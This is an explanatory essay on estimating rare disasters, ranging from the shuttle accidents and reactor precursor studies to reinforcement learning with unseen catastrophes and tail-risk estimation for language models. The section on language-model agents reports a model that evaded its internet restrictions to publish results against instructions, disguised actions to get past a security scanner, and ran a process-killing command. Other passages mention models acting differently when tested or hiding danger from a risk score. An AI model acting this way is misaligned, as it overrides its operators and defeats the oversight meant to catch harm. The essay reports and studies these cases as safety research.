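Investigators write nearly all such accounts after a disaster, when they know which warning mattered. Someone who starts from the shuttle's failed O-ring can trace memos about it back to 1981, but managers at the time saw that problem among hundreds of others, many of which never destroyed a shuttle. Some near misses really are false alarms, but AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, which covers workplace safety, says most people see near misses that way until something bad happens.

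Vaughan was aware of this danger and tried to reconstruct what people knew at each stage. But, as with the stories of failed funds, a careful reconstruction of one disaster can't show how often normalised deviance leads to an accident. Organisations sometimes relax a standard because they have learned that it was too strict. An organisation that stopped whenever something departed from its expectations would have the hot stove problem.

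Rasmussen's model is also difficult to refute. If an accident happens, the organisation must have crossed the boundary, and if none happens, it may not have reached the boundary yet. Testing the model requires estimating the boundary beforehand, for example by checking how many safeguards still work.

The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 is better evidence for Vaughan's account, because her book had appeared seven years earlier. Insulating foam had repeatedly broken off during launches and struck the shuttles, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance matter. On Columbia's last launch the foam made a hole in the wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return to Earth. Vaughan had described how an organisation could come to accept the kind of damage that caused the accident, though she had not predicted the accident itself.

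Experiments avoid much of the hindsight problem because the researchers decide who reads about a near miss before anyone makes a choice. Dillon and Tinsley's results are therefore stronger evidence than Challenger that lucky escapes encourage risk-taking. But they don't show how large the effect is in a real organisation, where people argue over decisions for months and someone may remember the last accident.

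## Reinforcement learning when the disaster is missing from training

The students who clicked unlabelled buttons in Hertwig and colleagues' experiment could learn about a risk only by sampling it. An AI agent trained by reinforcement learning is in the same position. It tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards actions that earned more. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, an episode is one attempt at the task, and the return is the total reward from an episode.

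### Why an unseen loss has no effect

A common approach, the policy gradient, starts by running a batch of N episodes. It then adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction

g = (1/N) × Σ (R_i − b) × ∇ log π_i

Here R_i is the return from episode i, and b is a reference level such as the average return. The last term, ∇ log π_i, is the direction of change that most increases the probability of the actions the agent took in that episode. The update therefore makes those actions more likely if the return was above b and less likely if it was below.

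The sum has one term for each episode in the batch. A disaster that didn't happen has no term, so its penalty can't affect the update. Raising the penalty from a million to a billion changes nothing if the agent never incurs it.

Suppose an agent can take a shortcut that adds 1 to its reward in every episode but has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a loss of 1,000,000. On average, the shortcut is worth

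1 − 1,000,000 / 100,000 = −9

per episode. If the agent takes it in 10,000 training episodes, the chance that the loss never appears is 0.99999^10,000, or 0.905. In those runs the shortcut looks like a free gain of 1.

The update then moves the policy in the wrong direction. Suppose the agent currently takes the shortcut half the time, and the policy has one parameter, the logarithm of the odds of taking it. The correct gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 × (−9) = −2.25, which would make the shortcut less common. In batches without the disaster, the average gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = +0.25, so training makes the shortcut more common.

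### When the loss does appear

Seeing the disaster once doesn't give the agent an accurate idea of its cost. After 10,000 episodes with the shortcut, the possible estimates of its value are:

| Disasters seen | Probability | Estimated value per episode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | +1 |
| One | 9.0% | −99 |
| Two or more | 0.5% | −199 or worse |

These estimates average −9, but no single training run produces an estimate near that. Reducing the standard error to 1 would take about 10 million episodes.

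Such swings make training unstable, so engineers often cap extreme rewards or the size of an update. A cap on losses can hide the danger permanently. If no loss can count for more than C, the shortcut appears to be worth 1 − C/100,000, which is positive for any cap below 100,000. With a cap of 1,000, its estimated value would be +0.99 even with unlimited data.

An agent can also forget a disaster it has experienced. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this with deep Q-networks, which predict the future reward from each action and choose the action with the highest prediction. As the agent gets better at avoiding a catastrophe, examples of it become scarce in the training data, and later updates overwrite what the network learned from them. The agent then drifts back towards the catastrophe.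 A large penalty doesn't prevent this, because the penalty disappears from the data along with the examples.

In one game, a player earns more by standing higher on a hill but falls off after going too far. The right policy is to move uphill below a certain point and downhill above it. The network learned a good policy quickly, but with more training it began moving uphill all the time and fell off again. In Cart-Pole, a standard test of balancing a pole, a perfect agent never drops the pole, but the network eventually failed at a constant rate. The games are small, but they are direct evidence that an agent can return to a disaster it had learned to avoid.

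Lipton and colleagues' remedy adds a second network that estimates the chance of a catastrophe within the next few steps. The agent subtracts a multiple of that estimate from its predicted reward. The second network trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe situations, and the dangerous ones stay in its data permanently. In the hill game, every agent with this addition stopped falling within 14 runs. Replaying past catastrophes more often, without the second network, didn't help.

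In some Cart-Pole runs, the second network detected danger only five moves before a failure, too late for the agent to recover. Results were less clear in the Atari game *Seaquest*, where the agents scored more points but died about as often as before.

### Making the disaster common in a simulator

Engineers who train an agent in a simulator can deliberately make a disaster happen more often, then correct for the change. In Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, the correction multiplies each outcome by a weight:

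weight of a disaster = ε / ε̂

weight of a normal outcome = (1 − ε) / (1 − ε̂)

The disaster has a true probability of ε and a probability of ε̂ in the simulator. If the simulator makes the shortcut fail half the time, each disaster has a weight of 0.00002 and each normal episode a weight of almost exactly 2. The weighted average is still −9, but the standard error falls to 1 after about 120 episodes instead of 10 million.

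Frank and colleagues' algorithm also adjusts ε̂ during training, according to how much the disaster contributes to the total value. They tested it on small, randomly generated environments where the rare event had a probability of 1 in 1,000. The standard method's estimates were less accurate than the new algorithm's, even with 2,300 times as many steps of experience.

A larger test used a telecommunications network linking ten North American cities, with no spare routes. Each link failed about once every four years. The algorithm raised the failure rate to about once every 54 days and quickly reached a stable estimate of the network's value. The standard method reached the same value but took much longer, and its estimates swung widely along the way.

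These tests only evaluated a fixed policy, and the agent's actions had no effect on whether the rare event occurred. *FIRE* (2022) applies the same weighting to an agent that also learns which actions to take, in a system that must handle server failures. Ciosek and Whiteson (2016) developed a policy gradient method that learns which conditions to simulate more often, and proved that it converges to a locally optimal policy.

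The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the disaster's probability. If engineers believed that the shortcut failed once in 10 million episodes, its value in the weighted simulation would be +0.9, no matter how many disasters they simulated. The shortcut breaks even at 1 in a million, so an estimate ten times too low is enough to make it look neutral.

Better use of ordinary data can help when a disaster develops in stages. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* shows that, for systems with a finite number of states, temporal difference learning can estimate rare-event quantities far more efficiently than averaging the outcomes of whole episodes. Because this method estimates each state's value from the values of the states that follow it, it can combine the first half of a path to disaster from one episode with the second half from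 another. It still needs data on every step. The shortcut causes its loss in a single step, so there would be no partial paths to combine.

### Training on the worst episodes

Instead of maximising the average return, an agent can train to improve its worst results. The usual target is expected shortfall, which researchers in this field call conditional value at risk. The agent runs a batch of episodes, keeps the worst fraction α and updates its policy using

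g = (1 / αN) × Σ (R_i − q) × ∇ log π_i

where the sum covers only the worst episodes and q is the return at the cut-off. With 400 episodes and α at 5%, the agent learns from 20 and discards 380. At 1% it learns from four.

Focusing on the worst 5% of episodes doesn't help if the disaster is missing from the batch. Suppose ordinary rewards vary slightly from one episode to the next. Until the shortcut fails, episodes that use it earn 1 more than the others, so the worst 5% are mainly episodes without it. The update discourages whatever the agent did in those episodes, which makes the shortcut more likely. A risk-averse agent can therefore learn to take the same dangerous shortcut as one trained only to maximize average reward.

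In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) identified another problem, which they call blindness to success. In their Guarded Maze, an agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32. The short route passes through a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The expected loss to the guard is only 6.4 points, so the short route is better on average, but the long route does better in the worst 5% of episodes.

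In as many as 90% of its episodes during training, the standard risk-averse agent reached neither the guard nor the target, and scored −32. The worst 5% of episodes then all had the same return, which was also the cut-off q. The difference between each return and the cut-off, R_i − q, was therefore zero, so the policy didn't change. The agent took the long route in up to half the episodes in a batch, but training never used those episodes because their returns weren't in the worst 5%.

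Larger batches make this worse. If a fraction β of episodes share the lowest return, and β is greater than α, Greenberg and colleagues prove that the chance of escaping within n updates is at most

n × exp(−2N × (β − α)²)

With β at 25%, α at 5% and batches of 400, that is less than 1 in 10 million over a million updates.

Their solution starts by training on all the episodes and gradually narrows the focus to the worst ones. It also simulates dangerous conditions more often. The agent learned the long route only with both changes. With only the gradual narrowing, it took the short route, and with only the more frequent danger, it got stuck.

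The combined method also beat the baselines in a driving game where the agent follows an erratic driver who occasionally brakes hard, cutting the average loss in the worst 1% of episodes by 28%. But the driver braked hard in about 4% of normal episodes, so a batch of 400 would usually contain around 16 examples. That makes hard braking much easier to learn about than a loss that appears once in 100,000 episodes.

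### Extrapolating from moderate losses

Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, tried to learn about extreme losses from moderately bad ones. They focused on the worst 0.2% of outcomes, which leaves only four in a batch of 2,000. Their method fits a curve called a generalised Pareto distribution to all losses above some lower threshold u, then uses the curve to estimate the average extreme loss:

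expected shortfall ≈ u + [σ / (1 − ξ)] × [1 + (s^ξ − 1) / ξ]

Here σ is the scale of the losses above u, ξ measures how heavy the tail is, and s is the share of losses above u divided by the target share. Suppose u is 10, 10% of losses exceed it, σ is 5 and ξ is 0.4. For the worst 0.2%, s is 50 and the estimate is about 97. The estimate uses 200 losses instead of four, but it depends heavily on ξ, and would be about 220 if ξ were 0.6.

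In the first experiments, the extreme-value method found the best policy faster than averaging the worst four losses did, especially when the tail was heavy. The test favoured the method, because Davar and colleagues drew the losses from the kind of distribution it assumes.

In a more realistic test, a bank had sold an option and could offset some of the risk by buying other, expensive options. The agent had to decide how much of one component of the risk to offset. Davar and colleagues simulated a million price paths for each of several policies and found that offsetting about 60% was best. With only 1,000 paths per update, the worst 0.1% is a single path, and the extreme-value method's errors were much smaller than those of simple averaging. Its advantage shrank with 10,000 paths, and neither method settled on exactly the right answer.

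The 2024 method recalculates the risk separately for every parameter of the policy, which is impractical for a neural network. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, removed this limit by calculating the derivatives for all parameters together. They applied the method to managing the risk of an option that pays out if a share, whose price could jump suddenly, rises from 100 to above 140 within 63 trading days. They trained two otherwise identical networks to reduce the average loss in the worst 0.1% of outcomes, one using the extreme-value estimate of that loss and the other using a simple average.

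| Hedging error (positive means a loss) | Simple average | Extreme-value method |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary market, mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Extreme scenarios, mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Extreme scenarios, 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Extreme scenarios, worst | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The extreme scenarios were 3,000 simulated paths from the 0.1% with the largest option payouts. The advantage persisted whether the networks trained on 50,000 paths or 400,000. Pérez Mendoza and Godin chose extreme scenarios on purpose, so they caution that the results don't imply an equal reduction in overall risk.

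The jumps that caused the losses were present in training. They occurred on average once every ten years, so about 1,200 of 50,000 three-month paths would contain one. The networks trained on many jumps and had to handle unusually harmful ones. The method also keeps ξ below 0.5, so it would tend to underestimate losses with heavier tails, including some of those Davar and colleagues tested.

### What engineers must already know

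Each remedy needs some information about the disaster in advance, which limits what it could do about a shortcut that has never yet failed:

| Method | What engineers need | Effect on a shortcut that has never failed |
|---|---|---|
| Second network that predicts danger (Lipton and colleagues) | Past catastrophes, and a way to recognise them afterwards | None, because there are no examples |
| Simulating the disaster more often (Frank and colleagues) | What the disaster is, its true probability and a simulator that can produce it | Can expose the danger if the probability is about right |
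| Simulating dangerous conditions more often (Greenberg and colleagues) | Control over some training conditions, and their normal frequencies | Helps only if those conditions include the cause of the loss |
| Extreme-value estimates (Davar and colleagues; Pérez Mendoza and Godin) | Enough moderate losses that follow the same pattern as the extreme ones | None, because there are no moderate losses |

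Engineers can often start guarding against a disaster once they know it is possible. If they suspect that the shortcut could fail, they can simulate the failure, forbid the action or require human approval for it. These methods wouldn't help if they had no reason to suspect the shortcut.

### Agents built on language models

Language-model agents can write software and operate computers, and developers often train and test them on whether they complete a task. If the score counts only whether code passes its tests, insecure code that passes scores as high as secure code. It may score higher if the secure version takes longer to write and the agent runs out of time. The harm appears only if an attacker finds the flaw. Unlike the shortcut's random failure, a security flaw is already in the code, so a reviewer can look for it before anyone exploits it.

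OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes harmful behaviour that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI had given some employees access to a model that could work on its own for long periods. In one task, the model was trying to train a small language model more efficiently. OpenAI had told it to post the results only on Slack, an internal messaging service, but the task's public instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions on its internet access, then submitted the results publicly.

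The results were good, so a score that measured only training efficiency would have counted this as a success. In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised its actions to get past it. Some of the steps looked acceptable on their own, which made the behaviour hard to catch with controls that check one action at a time.

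Earlier models had usually stopped when they met such restrictions, so their good behaviour was weak evidence of how a model that kept trying for hours would behave. The existing tests were informative about shorter tasks but didn't show what a more persistent model could do.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can stop the work. When OpenAI recreated a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the harmful actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

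One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on one machine. It timed out before doing any damage, and the damage might have been small even if it had finished.

The account is direct evidence that a model can pass a company's tests and still misbehave seriously in use. It is weaker evidence of hidden tail exposure, because the failures were probably not extremely rare if they surfaced during limited use. OpenAI also doesn't show that training had rewarded this behaviour. It's plausible that it had, since persistence helps a model finish difficult tasks, but testing this would require comparing models trained with different rewards.

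OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks. It didn't say how many tasks the model completed in that time, so we can't use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the failure rate.

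## Estimating the chance of a failure that has not yet happened

Counting trials without a disaster puts an upper limit on how often the disaster can happen, but for very rare disasters this takes an enormous number of trials. Investigators can also use indirect evidence, such as safeguards that failed one at a time, results that came close to disaster, and failures in weaker versions of the same system. Each method replaces the missing observations with an assumption, and a wrong assumption can make the estimate wrong by orders of magnitude.

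### Breaking the disaster into steps

American engineers had very few reactor accidents to count when the US government published its Reactor Safety Study in 1975. The study, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, instead calculated the risk at two plants from the failure rates of their parts. Pumps and valves fail often enough to have a record, even if the whole sequence of failures leading to an accident has never occurred. The study combined these rates using event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a loss of outside power, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one safeguard and works back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

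Suppose a plant loses outside power once every ten years. Each of its two emergency generators fails to start 1% of the time, and there is a 10% chance that outside power won't return before the batteries run out. If the generators fail independently, the yearly probability of damage to the reactor core by this route is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001

or once in a million years. Now add a 0.1% chance that a single cause, such as a flood or contaminated fuel, disables both generators. The chance that both fail rises from 0.01% to about 0.11%, and the accident becomes 11 times as likely.

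This method is weak on shared causes and on sequences that nobody thought to include. In March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima plant. The tsunami that followed flooded generators and electrical equipment at several reactors, and three cores melted.

The Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978 a review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group also urged regulators to learn more from plants' operating experience.

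In March 1979 a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had also stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had cut back the cooling too. But that reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve in about 20 minutes.

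The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which began in 1979, estimates how close such events came to an accident. Analysts enter the failures that occurred into the plant's event trees. They give everything else its usual chance of failing, including equipment that worked during the event, and calculate the probability that the event would have ended in core damage. This avoids the mistake of Dillon and Tinsley's participants, who treated a lucky escape as a success.

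In the example above, suppose outside power fails and one generator doesn't start. Because the generators share causes of failure, the other has about a 10% chance of failing too, so the event had about a 1% chance of ending in core damage. The commission counts an event as a precursor if the probability of core damage is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant one if it is at least 1 in 1,000. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's head, leaving only a thin inner liner. Nothing had gone wrong with the reactor's operation, but the commission put the probability of core damage at 6 in 1,000.

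The programme's first report, published in 1982, found 169 precursors between 1969 and 1979. It used these to estimate a rate of between 1.7 and 4.5 core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, or 34 to 90 times the Reactor Safety Study's rate. Even at the lower rate, American plants would have had eight or nine such accidents in their roughly 5,000 reactor-years of operation. They have had one, at Three Mile Island. Either the precursor estimate was too high, the reforms after 1979 made the plants much safer, or both.

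Worldwide, commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and had three severe core-damage accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If accidents are independent, the chance of at least that many depends on the assumed rate:

| Assumed rate per reactor-year | Expected accidents | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 32% |
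| 1 in 5,000 | 4 | 76% |

The record therefore suggests that the 1975 figure was too low for the world's reactors, but it doesn't rule the figure out. The study covered only two American plants, and Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design. Counting the three damaged reactors at Fukushima separately would give five accidents instead of three, though the same tsunami damaged all three reactors.

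### Extrapolating from the largest values seen

When a disaster is an extreme value of something measurable, such as a water level or a trading loss, analysts can estimate its probability by extrapolating from less extreme values. After the North Sea flood of 1953, a Dutch government committee recommended that dikes on the most populous stretch of coast withstand a water level expected once in 10,000 years. The committee had less than a century of good tide records from which to estimate that level.

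The usual method, called peaks over threshold, fits the generalised Pareto curve that Davar and colleagues used to all the values above some high threshold u. Extreme value theory shows that, for a wide range of distributions, the excesses above a high enough threshold approximately follow this curve. The probability that a value X exceeds the threshold by more than y is then

P(X > u + y) = ζ × (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

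Here ζ is the share of cases above the threshold, and σ and ξ are the scale and heaviness (or shape) of the tail, as before. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes ζ × e^(−y/σ). If ξ is negative, the values have a maximum, and the probability is zero beyond it.

Suppose 1% of cases exceed the threshold and the scale is 1:

| Shape (ξ) | Chance of exceeding the threshold by 5 | Chance of exceeding it by 20 |
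|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.00007 | 2 in 100 billion |
| 0.5 | 0.0008 | 0.00008 |

Changing the shape from 0 to 0.5 makes an excess of 5 about 12 times as likely, and an excess of 20 about 4 million times as likely, but the shape is hard to estimate. The standard method has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of values above the threshold. If the true shape is 0.5 and an analyst has 25 such values from about 2,500 cases, the standard error is 0.3, so the data could easily be compatible with a shape of 0. Lowering the threshold adds data, but more of it comes from ordinary cases that may not follow the curve.

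The method also assumes that the disaster arises in the same way as the smaller extremes. Analyzing the peso's small movements under the peg could not have revealed the size of the 1976 devaluation, because the devaluation came from a change of policy.

### Searching for failures and correcting the count

Testers can find failures faster by concentrating on dangerous conditions. They can then correct the count with the kind of weights that Frank and colleagues used, a method called importance sampling. After n trials, the estimated probability of failure is

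p̂ = (1/n) × Σ W_i × C_i

C_i is 1 if trial i fails and 0 otherwise, and W_i is the weight for that trial's starting conditions.

Suppose a robot starts in an awkward pose once in 10,000 runs and falls in a tenth of those runs, so it falls once in 100,000 runs overall. If a tester starts half of 1,000 trials from awkward poses, about 50 trials will end in a fall. Each fall has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, and 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000 gives the right answer, 1 in 100,000. Random testing would take about 100,000 runs to produce one fall.

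But suppose the robot also falls once in 50,000 runs that start from ordinary poses. The true rate is then 3 in 100,000. The test includes only 500 ordinary starts, so there is a 99% chance that it will miss this second kind of fall and give an estimate of about 1 in 100,000. In the other 1% of tests, a single ordinary fall, with a weight of about 2, raises the estimate to about 200 in 100,000. Over many tests the estimates average to the true rate, but a tester who runs only one will probably underestimate the risk.

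In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues tried to find dangerous starting conditions automatically. One of their agents controlled a simulated humanoid body and had to stay on its feet. After about 300,000 training episodes, it fell in about one of every 110,000 episodes. An evaluator who ran 10,000 random episodes would have a 91% chance of seeing no falls.

The agent fell too rarely to provide enough training data, so the researchers used falls by earlier versions of it, which fell more often, to train a neural network. The network predicted the chance of a fall from the starting pose and the agent's stage of training. To search for a failure, the researchers drew many random poses, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell. Across five agents, the search needed a median of 33 episodes to find a fall, compared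 with 110,000 for random testing. Random testing would have taken about 77 hours, while the search took 6 minutes after 70 minutes of training the network.

Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the poses that had caused falls during training. This usually found a failure sooner than random testing did. However, one agent handled all of those poses but still fell from others.

To estimate the failure rate, they chose poses in proportion to their normal frequency multiplied by the square root of their predicted risk. With 15,000 episodes, their estimate had a 95% chance of being within a factor of three of the true rate, which they had measured separately over 20 million episodes. Random testing needed 510,000 episodes to do as well. In a driving simulator, their method needed 750 episodes and random testing needed 11,000.

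The testers then compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 versions had not failed, so the episodes gave no basis for choosing among them. Using the predicted risks, the testers could pick a version more than three times as reliable as one chosen at random from those 36.

All this assumes that weaker versions of the agent fail in similar ways to the final one. The predictions need to identify the riskiest poses, but their overall level can be wrong, because halving every predicted risk leaves the ranking unchanged. A danger that only a capable agent can reach may not show up in earlier versions, much as OpenAI's earlier models showed few signs of how its more persistent one would behave.

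### Rare answers and rare prompts

A language model adds another source of chance, because it can answer the same prompt differently each time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small models 313 harmful requests and used another model to judge the answers. They first generated one answer to each request by always choosing the likeliest next word, then drew 10,000 random answers:

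| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The second column partly depends on how reliable the judge is. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would seem to have produced a harmful answer even if none had. Olmo's figure of 17.9% suggests that the judge isn't usually that unreliable, but its errors could still explain some of the increase.

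Angell and colleagues then used importance sampling to reduce the number of answers they needed. They altered a model's internal calculations so that it complied with harmful requests more often. If a harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original, it counts as 1/2,000 of a harmful answer. The estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The comparison left out requests for which none of the 10,000 answers were harmful, so it provides little evidence about the accuracy of much smaller estimates.

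Rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about 1 in a million. Another model reworded the request in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safeguards, and the estimate for the most dangerous rewording was 19%. Testing only one version of each request, even many times, can therefore miss most of the risk.

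Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied ways to estimate the chance that a random prompt causes a particular output. They used very small models, with up to four layers, and outputs of a single token (a word or part of a word). They measured the true probabilities, which were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, by running about 4.3 billion random prompts. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

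Importance sampling, which searched for prompts likely to produce the output, was the most accurate method. The alternative estimated the probability from the model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. One version splits each record of that activity into two parts, then recombines parts from different prompts as if they were independent. This turns n records into n² artificial ones without needing to find a prompt that causes the output.

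*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reported later experiments in which searching for prompts often failed for the rarest outputs and gave an estimate of exactly zero. Recombining the parts avoided this but tended to overestimate the chance, because the parts aren't independent. Parulekar and Liu's own method approaches the rare output through a series of less extreme levels of internal activity. It was often more accurate when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, but the older method could do better when they penalised underestimates much more heavily.

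### Forecasting the worst prompt

Developers also want to know how a model will behave on far more prompts than they can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, measured each prompt's chance p of producing a harmful output. Even if none of the test prompts produces one, some come closer than others. The method converts each chance into a score,

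ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory suggests that these points should lie near a straight line, which can be extended to rarer prompts.

Suppose the top 1% of prompts have at least a 1 in a million chance of producing a harmful output, and the top 0.1% have at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. If p is that minimum chance, −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, so a tenfold increase in rarity divides it by 1.5. If the same ratio holds for two more tenfold steps, −ln p falls to 4.1 and p rises to 1.7%. The forecast is then that the worst prompt in 100,000 will produce a harmful output about once in 60 attempts.

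Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of the tests, they measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which was much cheaper than generating and checking many answers. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, that share was 72%. They compared the method with fitting a bell curve to all the scores:

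| Result | Straight line through the highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error for the riskiest prompt | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Forecasts of that risk that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Typical error for the chance of at least one harmful output, forecast from 1,000 prompts | Factor of 20 | Factor of about 320 |

These factors come from averaging the errors on a logarithmic scale and converting the result back, so a minority of very large errors can raise them substantially. Forecasts were much closer in a smaller test that generated full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of harmful information. They were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, but were right only 75% of the time about whether the riskiest prompt would produce that information in more than half of its answers.

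In all these experiments, the test prompts and the deployment prompts came from the same source. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains how the forecast can fail even then. Suppose one prompt in 100 million is of an especially dangerous kind. A test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of including none, but ten billion deployment prompts would include about 100. If the dangerous kind doesn't resemble the others, a line through the test scores gives no information about it. The forecast can also fail if the true tail bends away from the line.

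One test of the forecast used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models. An offensive first word is a much simpler harm than most that developers worry about, but real prompts are a harder test than prompts generated from a single instruction.

Schwarzer and Niekum proposed training the model to make the forecast more accurate. At each step, they split a set of prompts into a small test group and a large deployment group, used the test group to forecast the highest risks in the deployment group, and adjusted the model to reduce the error. Without a safeguard, training could reduce the error by making the model more dangerous. In one experiment where a model had to keep a password secret, the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%.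 Their main method therefore uses only adjustments to individual scores that would reduce the risk.

With that safeguard, the squared error of the forecast on new passwords fell by a factor of about 60, so the typical error fell by a factor of about 8. In a game where an agent had to avoid traps on a grid, the squared error fell by a factor of 14. A gentler version of the training reduced the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2 and barely changed the model's other answers.

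Training a model to improve its own risk score could also teach it to hide the danger that the score is meant to measure. The password score was based only on the first token of each reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger model and found no leaks after training, compared with 388 before. They tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the most capable ones. The training also requires large samples of the dangerous kinds of prompt, so it can't prepare a model for a kind that nobody has thought of.

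### Choosing what to test

Every estimate of a failure rate depends on which prompts the testers use. OpenAI tried to make the prompts realistic in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), where a new model continued conversations that people had begun with its predecessor. In six of nine categories of forbidden content, this method forecast the rates of misbehaviour later observed in use more accurately than deliberately difficult prompts did.

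The simulation was most useful when behaviour had changed. In 8 of the 11 categories where the rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the rate better than assuming that the previous model's rate would continue. It did so in only 3 of the 9 categories where the rate changed less. The simulation can also miss rare failures, since 100,000 simulated conversations have a 90% chance of not including a failure that happens once in a million.

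Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, get around that difficulty by giving up realistic prompts. They generate artificial ones from a fixed random process, keep those that produce the most extreme behaviour, and look for similar prompts that produce even more extreme behaviour. If each of three rounds keeps the top 10%, and 40 of the 100 prompts in the last group cause the failure, the estimated probability is

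0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.0004

The method needs only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial models whose internal calculations are secret. With as few as 200 evaluations, it could estimate how often a model would produce extremely long or repetitive answers. The probabilities varied greatly with the process that generated the prompts, and Eshra and colleagues caution that these aren't estimates of how often the behaviour would happen in real use. Ordinary red teaming, in which testers search for prompts that make a model misbehave, finds failures but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

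Most of these experiments examined single answers, while an agent may take thousands of actions in one task. Angell and colleagues show how to extend importance sampling to longer conversations by multiplying the weights from each turn, but the products can vary enormously between conversations. If each turn has a weight of either 2 or 1/2, the weight of a 20-turn conversation can range from about one-millionth to about a million, and a few conversations may determine the whole estimate. Deliberately producing severe failures can also be dangerous, as Schwarzer and Niekum point out, especially if the agent has access to real systems.

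A model might also behave well only when it detects signs that it is being tested. Wu and Hilton suggest testing such a model on a distribution of inputs broad enough that anything the model could meet in use has at least a small probability, then estimating the chance of a catastrophic output. That chance could be far below 1 in a billion, the smallest probability in their experiments.

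## How supervisory stress tests of banks work

In a stress test, bank supervisors choose a disaster, such as a deep recession, and calculate how much each bank would lose in it. They mostly avoid estimating how likely the disaster is. The test doesn't have the main weakness of a clean record, which is that it can't show what a bank would lose in a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

Suppose two banks have made mortgage loans for ten years while house prices rose. A cautious bank lends 60% of a house's value, and a bold one lends 95% and charges more interest. Borrowers who couldn't pay sold their houses and repaid in full, so neither bank has lost anything and the bold one has earned more. If prices then fall 30%, a house that was worth $100 at the time of the loan sells for $70. The cautious bank still gets its $60 back, but the bold bank loses $25 on each such loan that defaults. A supervisor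 who knows the terms of the loans can calculate this loss while prices are still rising.

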